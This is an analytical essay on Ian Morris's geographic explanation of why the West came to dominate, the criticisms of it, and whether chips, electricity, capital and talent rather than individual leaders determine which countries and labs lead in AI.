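# Ian Morris's "maps, not chaps" thesis and the question of who leads in AI

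## What Morris argued about geography and the rise of the West

Ian Morris is a British historian and archaeologist who teaches at Stanford University. In *Why the West Rules—For Now*, Morris (2010) asks why Western Europe and North America came to dominate the world after about 1800. When the book came out, those regions held about one-seventh of the world's people and controlled about two-thirds of its economic output. Morris credits geography, arguing that which societies lead over the long run depends largely on their location and very little on culture, religion or the efforts of great individuals, though the value of a location changes as technology and organisation change.

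Morris's short form of the claim, as reported in Stanford Magazine's *Weighing History* (2011), is "It's all about maps, not chaps." The phrase comes from a verse by the English humorist E. C. Bentley, who invented the clerihew, a four-line rhyming joke about a famous person. Bentley opened his 1905 collection *Biography for Beginners* with a clerihew about biography, which The Kenyon Review's *June 10 Clerihew Day* (2010) reprints. It ends "Geography is about Maps, / But Biography is about Chaps." Speaking at the Carnegie Council in New York in November 2010, Morris misremembered the source as a book called *The Art of Biography*, which is the verse's first line. He also used Bentley's distinction between the two subjects to make a claim Bentley had not made, that geography explains history.

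The standard illustration of Morris's argument is the story of a Pekingese dog. In 1842 a British squadron fought its way up the Yangzi River and forced China to open its ports. In 1860 British officers looted the dog from the Summer Palace in Beijing and gave it to Queen Victoria, who named it Looty and kept it at Balmoral, her Scottish estate. Morris opens his book by imagining the reverse outcome, in which a Chinese governor comes to London in 1848 to dictate terms, Britain becomes a vassal of the Qing emperor, and Victoria's husband Albert must go to Beijing. Haven (2010), in *Professor's book touches on complicated social development, geography*, quotes Morris's explanation of why the dog went to Scotland and not the prince to China: "maps, not chaps, sent the little dog Looty to Balmoral."

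### The two answers Morris rejects

In *Social Development*, a long technical appendix that he published online, Morris (2010) places earlier explanations of Western dominance on a spectrum from long-term lock-in theories to short-term accident theories. Supporters of lock-in theories think that something in the distant past (Greek thought, Christianity, climate, natural resources) fated the West to dominate. Supporters of accident theories think that nothing much distinguished the West even in 1800, and that lucky breaks then gave it access to fossil fuels.

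Historians disagree partly over which regions to compare. Kenneth Pomeranz, a leading critic of lock-in, points out that China is as large and varied as the whole of Europe. Eighteenth-century England was ahead of the Chinese average, but the Yangzi delta, then the richest part of China, was also ahead of the European average. In the published excerpt of *Why the West Rules — For Now*, Morris takes this problem seriously and defines "East" and "West" without reference to values. The West is the set of societies that grew out of the farming societies that began in southwest Asia after the last Ice Age, and the East is the set that grew out of those between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers. He compares only the core of each, meaning its most developed region at a given date.

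By that measure, the record fits neither the view that the West's lead was locked in long ago nor the view that it began by accident around 1800. The West led for about 90 percent of the time since the late Ice Age, but the East led from roughly 550 to 1750 CE. Morris therefore needs a cause that operated throughout but favoured the West at some times and the East at others.

### How the meaning of geography changes

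Morris assumes that people in large groups are much alike everywhere, so biology cannot explain why regions differ. He also assumes that societies respond to pressure in similar ways, which rules out sociology as an explanation. His half-joking theorem is that change comes from "lazy, greedy, frightened people" who want easier, more profitable and safer ways of doing things and who rarely know what they are doing. In his account, the remaining difference is where people live.

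Morris argues that geography shapes how a society develops, and that this development changes how useful its geography is. For the first point, he draws on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. At the end of the Ice Age, only a few regions had wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. These species were most concentrated in an arc of foothills around the headwaters of the Euphrates, Tigris and Jordan, where farming began by about 9000 BCE. In China, where such species were somewhat scarcer, farming began a couple of thousand years later.

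Irrigation is the earliest example of the second half of the argument. Rain watered the foothills, but the plains of what is now Iraq got too little rain to farm without irrigation, so for thousands of years they were poor land. By about 5000 BCE people there had learned to store river water and channel it to their fields, and the plains then produced more than the hills where farming had started. The Western core moved downhill to Mesopotamia and then to Egypt because people could do more with the same rivers and rainfall.

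As states grew into empires, a navigable sea came to matter more than a river because ships could move food, armies and taxes, and Rome had the Mediterranean. The growth of empires at both ends of Eurasia turned the steppe between them into a highway for nomads, whose migrations helped break up both Rome and Han China. The East took the lead after China reunited in the sixth century and opened a new frontier of rice farming in the south, while the West never reunited.

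The turning point was the spread of two Chinese inventions, ships that could cross oceans and guns that worked. Both spread fast. The earliest known gun dates from 1288 and comes from Manchuria, and by 1328 a manuscript now in Oxford showed a better one. Until then, Western Europe had been a backwater on the Atlantic, far from the centres of wealth. Once ships could cross the ocean, the same position put it within about 3,000 miles of the Americas. Morris put the distance from China at 6,000 miles in his New York talk and 8,000 in his essay *The West Is Finding it Harder to get Its Own Way* (2011), at least twice as far on either figure.

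China had the seamanship to reach the Americas. When the admiral Zheng He sailed for Sri Lanka in 1405, he had nearly 300 vessels, 27,000 sailors and magnetic compasses; Columbus in 1492 had three ships and 90 men, and seldom knew where he was. Morris thinks East Asians would sooner or later have reached and colonised the Americas, but Europeans got there first because they had the shorter trip. This part of his argument depends most on the claim that people are alike, because he assumes that a Chinese state at the same distance would have done roughly what Spain and Britain did.

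Better transport had helped put Britain in the lead, and further improvements soon ended that lead. Steamships and railways opened up North America's resources, and the American economy, about half the size of Britain's in 1842, was by Morris's recollection twice its size in 1904. Container ships and jet aircraft later made it easier to trade across the Pacific, as sailing ships had done for the Atlantic, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and then China moved from the edge of the world economy towards its centre.

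### Why coal and steam paid in Britain and not in Song China

The industrial revolution is the hardest case for any such theory, because China seems to have had the ingredients first. By the twelfth century, under the Song dynasty, Chinese ironmakers used coke (a fuel made by baking coal) and Chinese workshops had machines for spinning and weaving. Yet China had no industrial revolution for many centuries afterwards. To explain this, Morris looks at whether machines would have been profitable, where others might look for a missing inventor or a culture that lacked a spirit of enquiry.

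The logic fits in one line. Suppose a machine saves *L* hours of labour a year at an hourly wage *w*, burns *F* tons of coal at a price *p*, and costs *K* a year to build and maintain. It is worth having when

*L* × *w* > *F* × *p* + *K*.

Morris makes the argument in words, but it amounts to the claim that two societies with the same engineering knowledge, and so the same *L*, *F* and *K*, can reach opposite decisions if their wages and coal prices differ.

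Morris traces Britain's high and rising wages in the eighteenth century to Atlantic trade. Trade between Europe, Africa and the Americas, much of it in enslaved people and the goods they produced, created large new markets, and the wealth it brought back pushed up British pay. Workers benefited, but manufacturers found it hard to undersell rivals in other European countries. This gave them a reason, which producers elsewhere lacked, to replace labour with machinery. Song producers had neither a large overseas market within reach nor rising wages, so a costly and unreliable machine would have gained them little.

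Coal affects the other side of the inequality. Britain had plenty of it, but as miners exhausted the shallow seams they dug below the water table and the pits flooded. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped them out. It burned so much fuel that it would have been too expensive to run almost anywhere else, but at the mouth of a coal mine *p* was close to zero, so the fuel hardly mattered. Flooded mines thus made steam power profitable while it was still inefficient, and decades of use gave engineers the chance to improve it. James Watt's more efficient design, patented in 1769, lowered *F* far enough for steam to pay in places where coal was expensive, and factories, railways and steamships followed.

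Atlantic navigation also forced Europeans to ask practical questions about winds, tides and the stars, and Morris credits the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century to those questions rather than to superior cleverness. He holds that British, French and Chinese technology were still not very different in the eighteenth century, but that the rewards for developing it further were different.

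Incentives explain why many people in Britain would be trying to build such an engine and why a working one would spread, but not why Newcomen was the one to build it or why he did so in 1712. Morris does not need to explain those details, because he is asking why the industrial revolution happened in Britain, and in his view another tinkerer would have built the engine before long.

### The social development index

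Claims that one region "led" another need a measure, and much of the book's novelty lies in supplying one. Morris defines social development as a society's ability to master its physical and intellectual surroundings and get things done. He insists that it is no measure of moral worth or happiness. He scores it on four traits:

- energy capture, the kilocalories of food, fuel and raw materials that people use per head per day
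- organisation, for which the size of the largest city stands in
- war-making capacity
- information technology, meaning the means of storing and sharing knowledge, from writing onwards

For each trait, Morris gives 250 points to the region that scored highest in 2000 CE and scores everything else in proportion. Americans had the highest energy capture in 2000, at about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, so one point equals 920 kilocalories. Romans at the height of the empire captured about 31,000, or about 34 points. A city of a million people, such as ancient Rome, adds only about nine more, because the maximum is based on Tokyo's population of almost 27 million.

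Across all the traits, the West scores about 906 points in 2000 and the East about 565. War-making capacity accounts for about 70 percent of the Western lead. Morris put American capacity at twenty times that of the East, so the West received 250 points for that trait and the East 12.5. The East led on organisation, since Tokyo was larger than New York, and was not far behind on information technology.

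For most of history the scores were tiny and the two regions were close. The Roman core and, a thousand years later, the Song core both climbed to about 43 points and then stalled. Morris calls this a "hard ceiling" because societies that relied on plants, animals and muscle could not capture much more than 30,000 kilocalories per person per day, and only fossil fuels let them exceed that limit. The Western core moved far more than the Eastern one. It stayed near the eastern Mediterranean for most of the period up to about 1400, moved through Italy, Spain and France to north-west Europe, and was in North America by 2000. The Eastern core stayed around the Yellow and Yangzi rivers until the nineteenth century. The Western core's movement is consistent with Morris's theory, in which the value of a location changes.

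Morris grants that the scores contain mistakes and asks whether they are big enough to change the shape of the curves. To test this, he redrew the curves with one region's scores raised by 10 percent and the other's lowered by 10 percent, and used 20 percent in one version. He also tried an index of energy capture alone, in which the East is still ahead of the West between about 550 and 1750. Critics have disputed the choice of traits as well as the numbers, but the broad timing of the Eastern lead does not depend on any single estimate.

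### When the East catches up

If the scores keep rising as they did in the twentieth century, the East catches up with the West in 2103, at around 5,000 points. Morris told his New York audience that this was a "wonderfully ridiculous prediction", too precise to take literally. If change keeps accelerating, he puts the date at about 2050.

Morris has described the 2103 projection as linear, which cannot mean that each region gains the same number of points every century. By his reckoning, energy capture per person about doubled over the twentieth century, city size quadrupled, war-making capacity rose fifty-fold and information technology eighty-fold. Dividing the West's scores in 2000 by those multiples gives it about 170 points in 1900, and so a gain of about 735 over the century. Another 735 would take it to only about 1,640 in 2100. The East would also never catch up, because its entire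 score in 2000 was 565, so it must have gained fewer points than the West.

The figures work if the scores grow by a constant percentage. The West's score rose a little more than fivefold in the twentieth century, and another century at that rate would take it to about 4,800, then to 5,000 around 2103. "Linear" probably refers to the straight line that such growth forms on a logarithmic scale, which Morris often uses for his graphs. His remark that the coming century would bring four times as much change as the previous 15,000 years makes sense only on this reading.

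The 2103 date, however, depends on a difference in growth rates of less than half a percentage point. For the scores to meet at 5,000 points that year, the Western score must grow by about 1.7 percent a year and the Eastern by about 2.1. If the difference were 0.3 points, they would not meet until the late 2150s. The prediction that the East will overtake the West is much better supported than the date. Morris himself doubts that the change will matter much, since he thinks that by then technology may have made geography meaningless or a collapse may have ended the race.

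### Two questions about AI

Morris wrote about regions over centuries. Applying his thesis to single companies over a few years goes beyond anything he argued in the book, and it needs its own evidence. It also raises two separate questions about AI leadership, which here means being ahead in building the most capable AI.

The question of who leads in AI has two parts. The first is which country or company leads, and whether advanced chips, electricity, capital and skilled people determine this as rivers and oceans once did. The second is whether it matters who runs a lab, or whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading companies, would have built much the same systems at much the same time, and with the same care, under different heads. The two answers may differ, just as wages and coal may explain why steam power came from Britain without explaining what a different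 inventor or owner would have done with the engine.

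## Critics of the thesis and Morris's own exceptions for individuals

Most reviewers of *Why the West Rules—For Now* admired its range. The historian David Armitage (2010), in *Maps Vs Chaps*, credited Morris with "a nose for the really big questions". Critics objected that he explained almost everything by geography. In *Is it down to the maps or the chaps?*, Dan O'Brien, economics editor of The Irish Times, called the book a major contribution to world history but found its central theory unconvincing. Attributing differences between civilisations to geography "always and everywhere", he wrote, "borders on absurd reductionism". He also thought that Morris, who describes people as lazy, greedy and frightened, left out curiosity and the desire for status, which also drive innovation. That omission would damage the thesis only if those motives were stronger in some regions than in others.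 Otherwise, geography still has to account for the differences.

Paul Bennett, in Socialist Standard's *End of geography* (2012), found it astonishing that "capitalism" is missing from the index of Morris's book. He argued that people looking for easier and more profitable ways of doing things often made others work for them, and that life in the first factories was neither easy nor safe. Yet Bennett defended geographical explanation against the charge of determinism. He argued that critics who blame African poverty on the slave trade rather than the environment still have to explain why Europeans enslaved Africans and not the reverse.

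### Culture, ideas and institutions

Ricardo Duchesne (2011), a historical sociologist, argued in the journal *Reviews in History* that Morris leaves out what made Europe different. He says the Greeks inherited an aristocratic culture of competition from earlier Indo-European warriors. Philosophers, poets and athletes won fame by outdoing their rivals, and Europeans kept up the habit, producing a "continuous sequence of original giants" from Greece to modern times. He argues that Chinese thinkers mostly reworked existing traditions. His best evidence is that English printers issued about 6,000 titles in the 1620s and about 56,000 in the 1790s, when England was tiny beside China, while the Qing emperors banned more than 10,000 works between 1774 and 1789.

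Duchesne also objects to Morris's treatment of science. Morris wrote that China's "evidential research" movement paralleled Europe's scientific revolution except that it produced no mechanical model of nature. Duchesne replies that the movement's members were studying ancient texts and had no such programme.

The review mixes these arguments with a polemic against multiculturalism, and some of it misreports the book. Morris replied in the same journal. He said that the missing mechanical model was his whole point, because having such a model explains why European science pulled ahead, and Atlantic navigation explains why Europeans developed one. He called Duchesne's lists of great Europeans "analytically pointless", since anyone could compile similar lists for Persia, India or China. He also argued that a culture dating back to the Greeks cannot easily explain why the East led for 1,200 years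 in between.

That last argument is strong if one accepts Morris's measure of who led. The printing figures are harder for him to dismiss because they do compare the two regions. Morris could attribute them to Atlantic trade, but trade and print grew together, so the figures cannot show which was the cause.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, whom Parry (2013) interviewed for *The Shape of History*, likes the scale of Morris's work but thinks that ideas have effects of their own. His example is Max Weber's argument that the Protestant Reformation encouraged individualism and literacy, which then shaped capitalism. Morris holds that each age gets the thought it needs. His main example is the Axial Age, the centuries around 500 BCE that produced Confucianism, Buddhism, Greek philosophy and much of the Hebrew Bible. Morris notes that populations from China to the Mediterranean at least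 doubled between 1000 and 500 BCE. Kings who had claimed private access to the gods became managers of large bureaucracies, and people looked for new ways to reach the divine for themselves.

Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours questioned Morris about this in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). Morris said that nobody had found convincing evidence of a single source from which these ideas spread. He had also helped test, in a *Current Biology* paper, whether such religions appear once energy capture and income reach a certain level, and he called the result a plausible case but not a knockout. If several thinkers reached similar ideas independently, no one of them was indispensable to the general shift. Wiblin pointed out, however, that Confucianism, Christianity, Islam and Buddhism all flourished in farming societies. Material conditions evidently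 allowed very different beliefs, and the founders' choices may have decided which ones people came to hold.

The historian Sverre Bagge (2020) raises a similar objection in *History, Archaeology and Cultural Comparison*. He calls the book brilliant but its approach "staunchly materialistic", and faults Morris for underrating institutions such as the state. France, like Britain, faces the Atlantic, so access to that ocean cannot by itself explain why Britain industrialised first. Morris did not answer Bagge directly, but in the interview he conceded much of the point. He said that Britain and the Netherlands found the most effective ways to channel the new Atlantic wealth, and that mistakes by French and Belgian leaders were a large part of why the Industrial Revolution did not begin there. Energy flows, he said, "set up the costs and benefits of any decision you make". On this account, geography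 determines which choices will benefit a country, but its government may still choose badly.

### Objections to the index and to "the West"

The most careful criticism of the social development index comes from the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, whose comparison of England with the Yangzi delta Morris had taken seriously. In *How Big Should Historians Think?*, Pomeranz (2011) accepts that a crude index is better than none and finds it hard to think of better traits than Morris's four for which data exist, but he doubts that one scale can measure development across 15,000 years.

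The trouble comes from the way Morris scales the traits. Each has a maximum of 250 points, set in 2000 CE. If the region that set the maximum has multiplied its capacity *g* times since an earlier date, its score at that date is

250 ÷ *g*.

Morris's index weights its traits equally in 2000 but very unequally at earlier dates. Western energy capture rose about sixfold after 1800, so the West gets about 41 points for it in that year. Morris estimates that war-making capacity rose fifty-fold in the twentieth century, so the West gets only 5 points for it in 1900. In 1770, neither the West nor the East earns a full point for war-making or for information technology. As a result, energy capture supplies 75 to 90 percent of the total score at most dates before the Industrial Revolution.

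Pomeranz works out some odd results of Morris's scoring. In 1800 the two regions differed by about 6 percent in energy capture, which is worth a little over two points, more than four times what the West gains for all its military progress between 3000 BCE and Napoleon. A pre-industrial state that doubled its literacy rate would barely raise its score, even though it might govern its frontiers and supply its armies much better.

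This also weakens Morris's check against energy capture alone. Before 1800 the full index is already mostly an index of energy capture, so the two are bound to match on when the East led. Energy use is also a rough guide to what a society can do. Canadians use about twice as much energy per head as the Japanese, and Pomeranz notes that beef stew followed by ice cream takes far more energy to produce than stir-fried chicken and berries. The gap between East and West in 1800 was about 2,000 kilocalories per person per day, small enough that climate or diet could account for much of it.

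Pomeranz would call what Morris measures "power" and would build separate indices for shorter periods. He told Parry that the difference between a fifteenth-century and an eighteenth-century cannon mattered enormously at the time, but all but vanishes on a scale that also includes the American nuclear arsenal. In his reply to Duchesne, Morris said that the index makes the debate explicit, so critics can show exactly where he went wrong. Pomeranz could do this in his review by tracing the problem from Morris's published figures. Morris did not claim that the index makes the debate objective, because it rests on too many assumptions for that.

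Both critics reject Morris's definition of the West. Duchesne thinks it arbitrary to put Iraq, Egypt and the Islamic world in the same category as Europe. Pomeranz thinks that "East" and "West" are too varied to treat as units and that much of the world fits neither. He asks, for example, whether Vietnam joined the West when France colonised it. The definition affects the argument because for most of the period the Western lead belonged to the Middle East and the eastern Mediterranean. An early start in farming can explain that lead, but it does little to explain Britain's position in 1800, which Morris explains by the Atlantic. The West's lead for 90 percent of the period is therefore weak evidence that north-west Europe was always likely to end up ahead.

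Pomeranz also finds a role for chance in Morris's own account. Morris argues that Europe escaped the old ceiling on development partly because Russia and China had closed the steppe to nomadic invaders. Some of the campaigns against the Mongols were close, and a different result would presumably have changed what followed. Pomeranz doubts that the link was strong, because Britain had little pasture for nomads' horses and had been fairly safe from nomads for centuries. But if Morris is right about the steppe, battles and generals are part of the explanation after all.

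### How the size of the question changes the answer

Morris accepts that individuals matter. He told Wiblin that whether "vast impersonal forces" or the "very important person" matters more depends on the question. The smaller the question, he said, "the more the causal power shifts over to the accidental, to the individual."

He illustrates this with James Watt, who made the steam engine efficient enough for use away from coal mines, and Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton. Morris uses geography to explain why countries around the North Atlantic came to dominate the world, and neither man is essential to that explanation. But both are needed to explain why this began in Britain between roughly 1718 and 1820. If neither had been born, Morris thinks, Europeans would still have become dominant, but later, and the centre of innovation might have been the Netherlands or northern France.

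But Morris also says that some historians think British industry would have advanced faster without Watt. Boulton helped persuade Parliament to grant Watt a special patent, which held back rival engine builders for about 20 years by Morris's recollection. Watt also refused to work on high-pressure engines because he feared they would explode, though railways needed them because they were light enough to put on wheels. A Cornish engineer had to find a way round the restrictions. So even where an individual clearly made a difference, historians can disagree about whether he sped things up or slowed them down.

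Leaders can also matter by recognising how the value of their country's location has changed. By about 1550 Britain's position on the Atlantic was becoming an advantage, but until about 1700 many influential people still thought the country's future lay in alliances with Protestant powers on the continent. Others argued for trade and empire overseas, and eventually won. In Morris's account, the advantage existed whether or not anyone saw it, but somebody had to act on it for Britain to benefit.

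Morris considers Adolf Hitler the most promising case for those who think individuals decide events. He says that if a bus had killed Hitler in 1935, the Second World War would certainly not have been the same. But Germany would still have had its grievances and industrial strength. Another leader might have waited for that strength to take effect, fought a limited war, or fought one without trying to exterminate the Jews. Stalin might have attacked central Europe, and Japan would have been expanding in any case, so Morris thinks a major war was still quite possible. He also insists on specifying what changes in the hypothetical, since a world in which Hitler was never born differs from one in which an assassin kills him just before he becomes chancellor.

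The choice of question has moral consequences here, because a person can greatly affect how much people suffer without changing the largest historical pattern. If the war had been limited and there had been no Holocaust, the scores of East and West in 2000 might have been much the same, but millions of people would have lived.

### The Kennedy test

On the largest question, Morris sets a demanding test, which is whether anyone acting alone has ever been able to overturn the balance of development between East and West. He applied it first to Muhammad, whom he regards as a great man and whose religion changed the world in many ways. By Morris's figures, the East overtook the West in about 550, some twenty years before Muhammad was born. Western development was already falling with the collapse of Rome, while the East was recovering from the fall of Han China. Islam then united much of the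 old Byzantine Empire and became the most developed part of the West. Morris thinks the West would have declined further without Islam, but the decline continued.

He treats the Chinese treasure fleets differently. Historians often cite the decision to end these fifteenth-century voyages as the mistake that lost China its chance at the Americas. Morris answers that no one person made the decision, since a series of emperors and hundreds of senior officials shared in it. This supports his claim about individuals but does not show that geography determined the outcome, because a government can make a bad choice collectively. His argument about distance is stronger, because the fleets were sailing to Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean and had little reason to head east into an empty Pacific.

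According to Morris, the first person to pass the test was John F. Kennedy in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Pomeranz notes that in the book Morris names the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev alongside Kennedy. Earlier rulers could do great damage, but larger forces could undo it over the following generations. A nuclear war could destroy a whole core region too quickly for any such correction to begin. Morris's definition of the West included both superpowers, so a war between them could have ended the West's lead in days. He adds that quite a lot of people now have this power.

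The test is what a person could have done, so Kennedy passes it even though he did not start a war. His power came from his office and from weapons that thousands of people had built, so any president in 1962 would have had it, but how he used it depended on Kennedy himself. The power was also purely destructive, and Morris names nobody who could have raised a region's development by a comparable amount. Nuclear weapons are his main example, but the reasoning would apply to any technology that lets one decision take effect before others can respond.

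### Whether the thesis can be tested

In his 2010 book, Morris already made the exception for 1962 and asked about whole regions over millennia, so these concessions are not a retreat in response to criticism. They make the thesis more precise and much narrower than its slogan, "maps, not chaps," which is false as a general statement about history on Morris's own account. His examples don't contradict the thesis as an explanation of which end of Eurasia was more developed in a given century.

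Korea seems to be a counterexample to Morris's thesis. Since 1945 two governments have ruled the peninsula, and one has produced a rich country and the other a poor one. Their locations are too similar to explain the difference. Morris could reply that neither Korea is the core of the East, so the East's score would be much the same whether Korea was rich or poor. That reply is fair if he chose the scale of his question in advance, but if he can dismiss any counterexample as too small after seeing it, no evidence could count against the thesis. Morris also does not say how large a change in development a person must cause, or how long it must last, to pass his test.

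Morris also has few cases. The lead changed hands only twice in 15,000 years, and he worked out what geography meant at each date already knowing who came out ahead. Pomeranz similarly complains that Morris can identify the "hard ceiling" only in retrospect and from two main examples, Rome and Song China. The forecast that the East will catch up is a real prediction, but Morris assumes other things remain equal, and the date he gives is decades away.

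Morris admits that theories about individuals and larger forces are hard to test rigorously, but one of his examples suggests a way to judge particular cases. Diocletian restored order to the Roman Empire in the 280s, but several emperors in the 270s had started to rebuild the same bargain with the empire's elites before rivals killed them. Morris says Diocletian's great contribution was to stay alive. If other people are already attempting the same thing, removing one of them probably changes little beyond the timing. This describes Watt fairly well, because engineers in many places were experimenting with steam. It fits Hitler less well because, as Wiblin pointed out, none of the several violent right-wing parties in Germany in the early 1930s was bound to take power.

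## The case that structural factors decide who leads in AI

Morris has not applied "maps, not chaps" to AI companies, and nobody else appears to have done so. He did discuss AI in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said it was going to become "an unstoppable force" and compared preventing it to stopping a more intelligent species from replacing its competitors. He said Neanderthals probably could not conceive of the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organise a response. He called the belief that people control the process "wildly overoptimistic", though he granted that they have some input.

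Those remarks are about whether AI will arrive, not who will lead when it does. Morris has also softened his "maps, not chaps" slogan. In *Is geography destiny?* (2022), an interview with The Hub about his book on Britain and Brexit, he said that writing on a more human scale had shown him how much "it's maps and chaps".

If structural factors decide who leads in AI, a company or country leads because it has chips, electricity, capital and skilled people, and others with the same inputs would have built much the same systems at about the same time, whoever ran the labs.

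### Who has the chips, power, money and people

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Late-2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, put 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

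Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at that date, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This figure counts chips by owner rather than location and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's total compute. That implies China had the equivalent of around two million H100s in all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million.

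China cannot easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, its main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. This makes Taiwan indispensable to the industry, even though it is not a leading builder of AI models.

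Electricity is distributed differently. In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 put the 2030 figure at 1,000. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* cites an earlier IEA projection that the United States and China would account for 80 percent of the growth, and that American data centres would use 425 terawatt-hours by 2030.

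China is adding power much faster than chips. It will account for almost half of the growth in the world's electricity demand over four years, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*, and add capacity equivalent to everything the European Union now consumes. In the United States, slow grid connections have pushed developers towards building their own gas-fired plants beside their data centres.

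A simple model shows why China's power has not put it ahead. Suppose a country has *N* AI chips, can deliver *P* watts to its data centres, and needs *w* watts to run and cool each chip. The number of chips it can run is

min(*N*, *P* ÷ *w*).

China is short of chips (*N*), so extra power stations add little to its AI capacity. The United States has the chips but is increasingly short of power (*P*). If China could get enough chips, its electricity would suddenly become a great advantage. Song China was in a similar position, since it had coke but lacked the high wages that made machines profitable.

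Capital is also concentrated. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise 75 percent in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Five of them now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

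The evidence on skilled people is thinner. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, cites a count by The Economist in which China and the United States have the most top AI researchers. The count is based on where researchers work, and people move to places that offer them chips and high pay, so a country's lead in AI may attract talent as well as result from it.

The same doubt applies to all four inputs, since investors give money to companies that are already winning. But much of the American advantage is older than the current race. Amazon, Google and Microsoft built large data-centre businesses before chatbots were popular, and Nvidia was already selling the chips that AI researchers wanted. Some small models also do very well, which is harder to reconcile with the structural case. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks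 with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its developers chose their training data more carefully. However, following usually costs less than leading, and several benchmarks cover only part of what frontier models can do.

### The same discovery in two places

If conditions matter more than individuals, different people should often make the same discovery at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that every generation has plenty of able people, so what they invent depends mainly on the knowledge already available. By this argument, someone was bound to build a steamboat once boats and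 steam engines existed.

A modern example came from AI in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. Better algorithms were known, but the hypothesis was that the time must grow at least as fast as 2^(*δn*) for some fixed *δ* above zero. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

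Anthropic dates its core algorithm to October 16, when an internal Claude model found it with no human input. OpenAI published its proof ten days later, so Claude cannot have taken the idea from it, and in that sense the two discoveries were independent. But both companies train their models on much the same published mathematics, use similar methods and try them on the same famous problems. These shared conditions support the structural case because they explain why two labs could succeed within days of each other. Because both labs had these resources, the episode provides little evidence about what a lab without them could have done.

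Arithmetic makes the point more precise. If *k* labs work on a problem and each has an independent chance *p* of solving it within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With four labs and *p* at one half, the chance that at least one lab succeeds is about 94 percent. Removing one lab lowers it only to 87.5 percent. Removing a lab matters much more when there are only two, since the chance then falls from 75 to 50 percent. The formula overstates the chance of success if all the labs rely on the same idea, because they would fail together if that idea were wrong.

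Lists of multiple discoveries have a built-in bias, too, because they leave out discoveries that someone could have made but nobody did. They also don't show where a discovery will produce an industry. They are good evidence that particular inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence about which country or company will lead.

### First place changes hands

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. On October 28, 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The next day, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third.

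It is hard to credit a three-week lead to one person's exceptional judgement. The companies are close together, as one would expect when they buy from the same suppliers, read the same papers and hire from the same small group of researchers. But the timing of releases exaggerates how often the lead changes. Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, and a company that has just released a model has a good chance of being ahead of one that is about to. The index also covers only the models that companies let Artificial Analysis test, and the labs have stronger unreleased ones.

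The leading AI companies trade places with each other more often than other companies displace them. In those weeks, the same three companies held the top places, and dozens of others did not come close. Structural factors have to explain both that gap and the small differences among the leaders.

### Mechanize and "the tech tree"

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the boldest statement of technological inevitability. It sets out the view of Mechanize, their startup, which aims to automate all work and hopes to profit from doing so. The essay compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. It ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", so the founders have an interest in persuading recruits that their work will bring the outcome forward without changing it. That interest does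 not refute the argument, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

Barnett and colleagues argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, so inventors discover a "tech tree" rather than design it. Much of their evidence is multiple discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to the Aztecs, who had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, despite some 10,000 years of separation from the Old World.

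Their AI example is GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train such a model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap fits their claim that inventions follow soon after they become possible, but it does not show that someone else would have trained such a model in 2022 without OpenAI.

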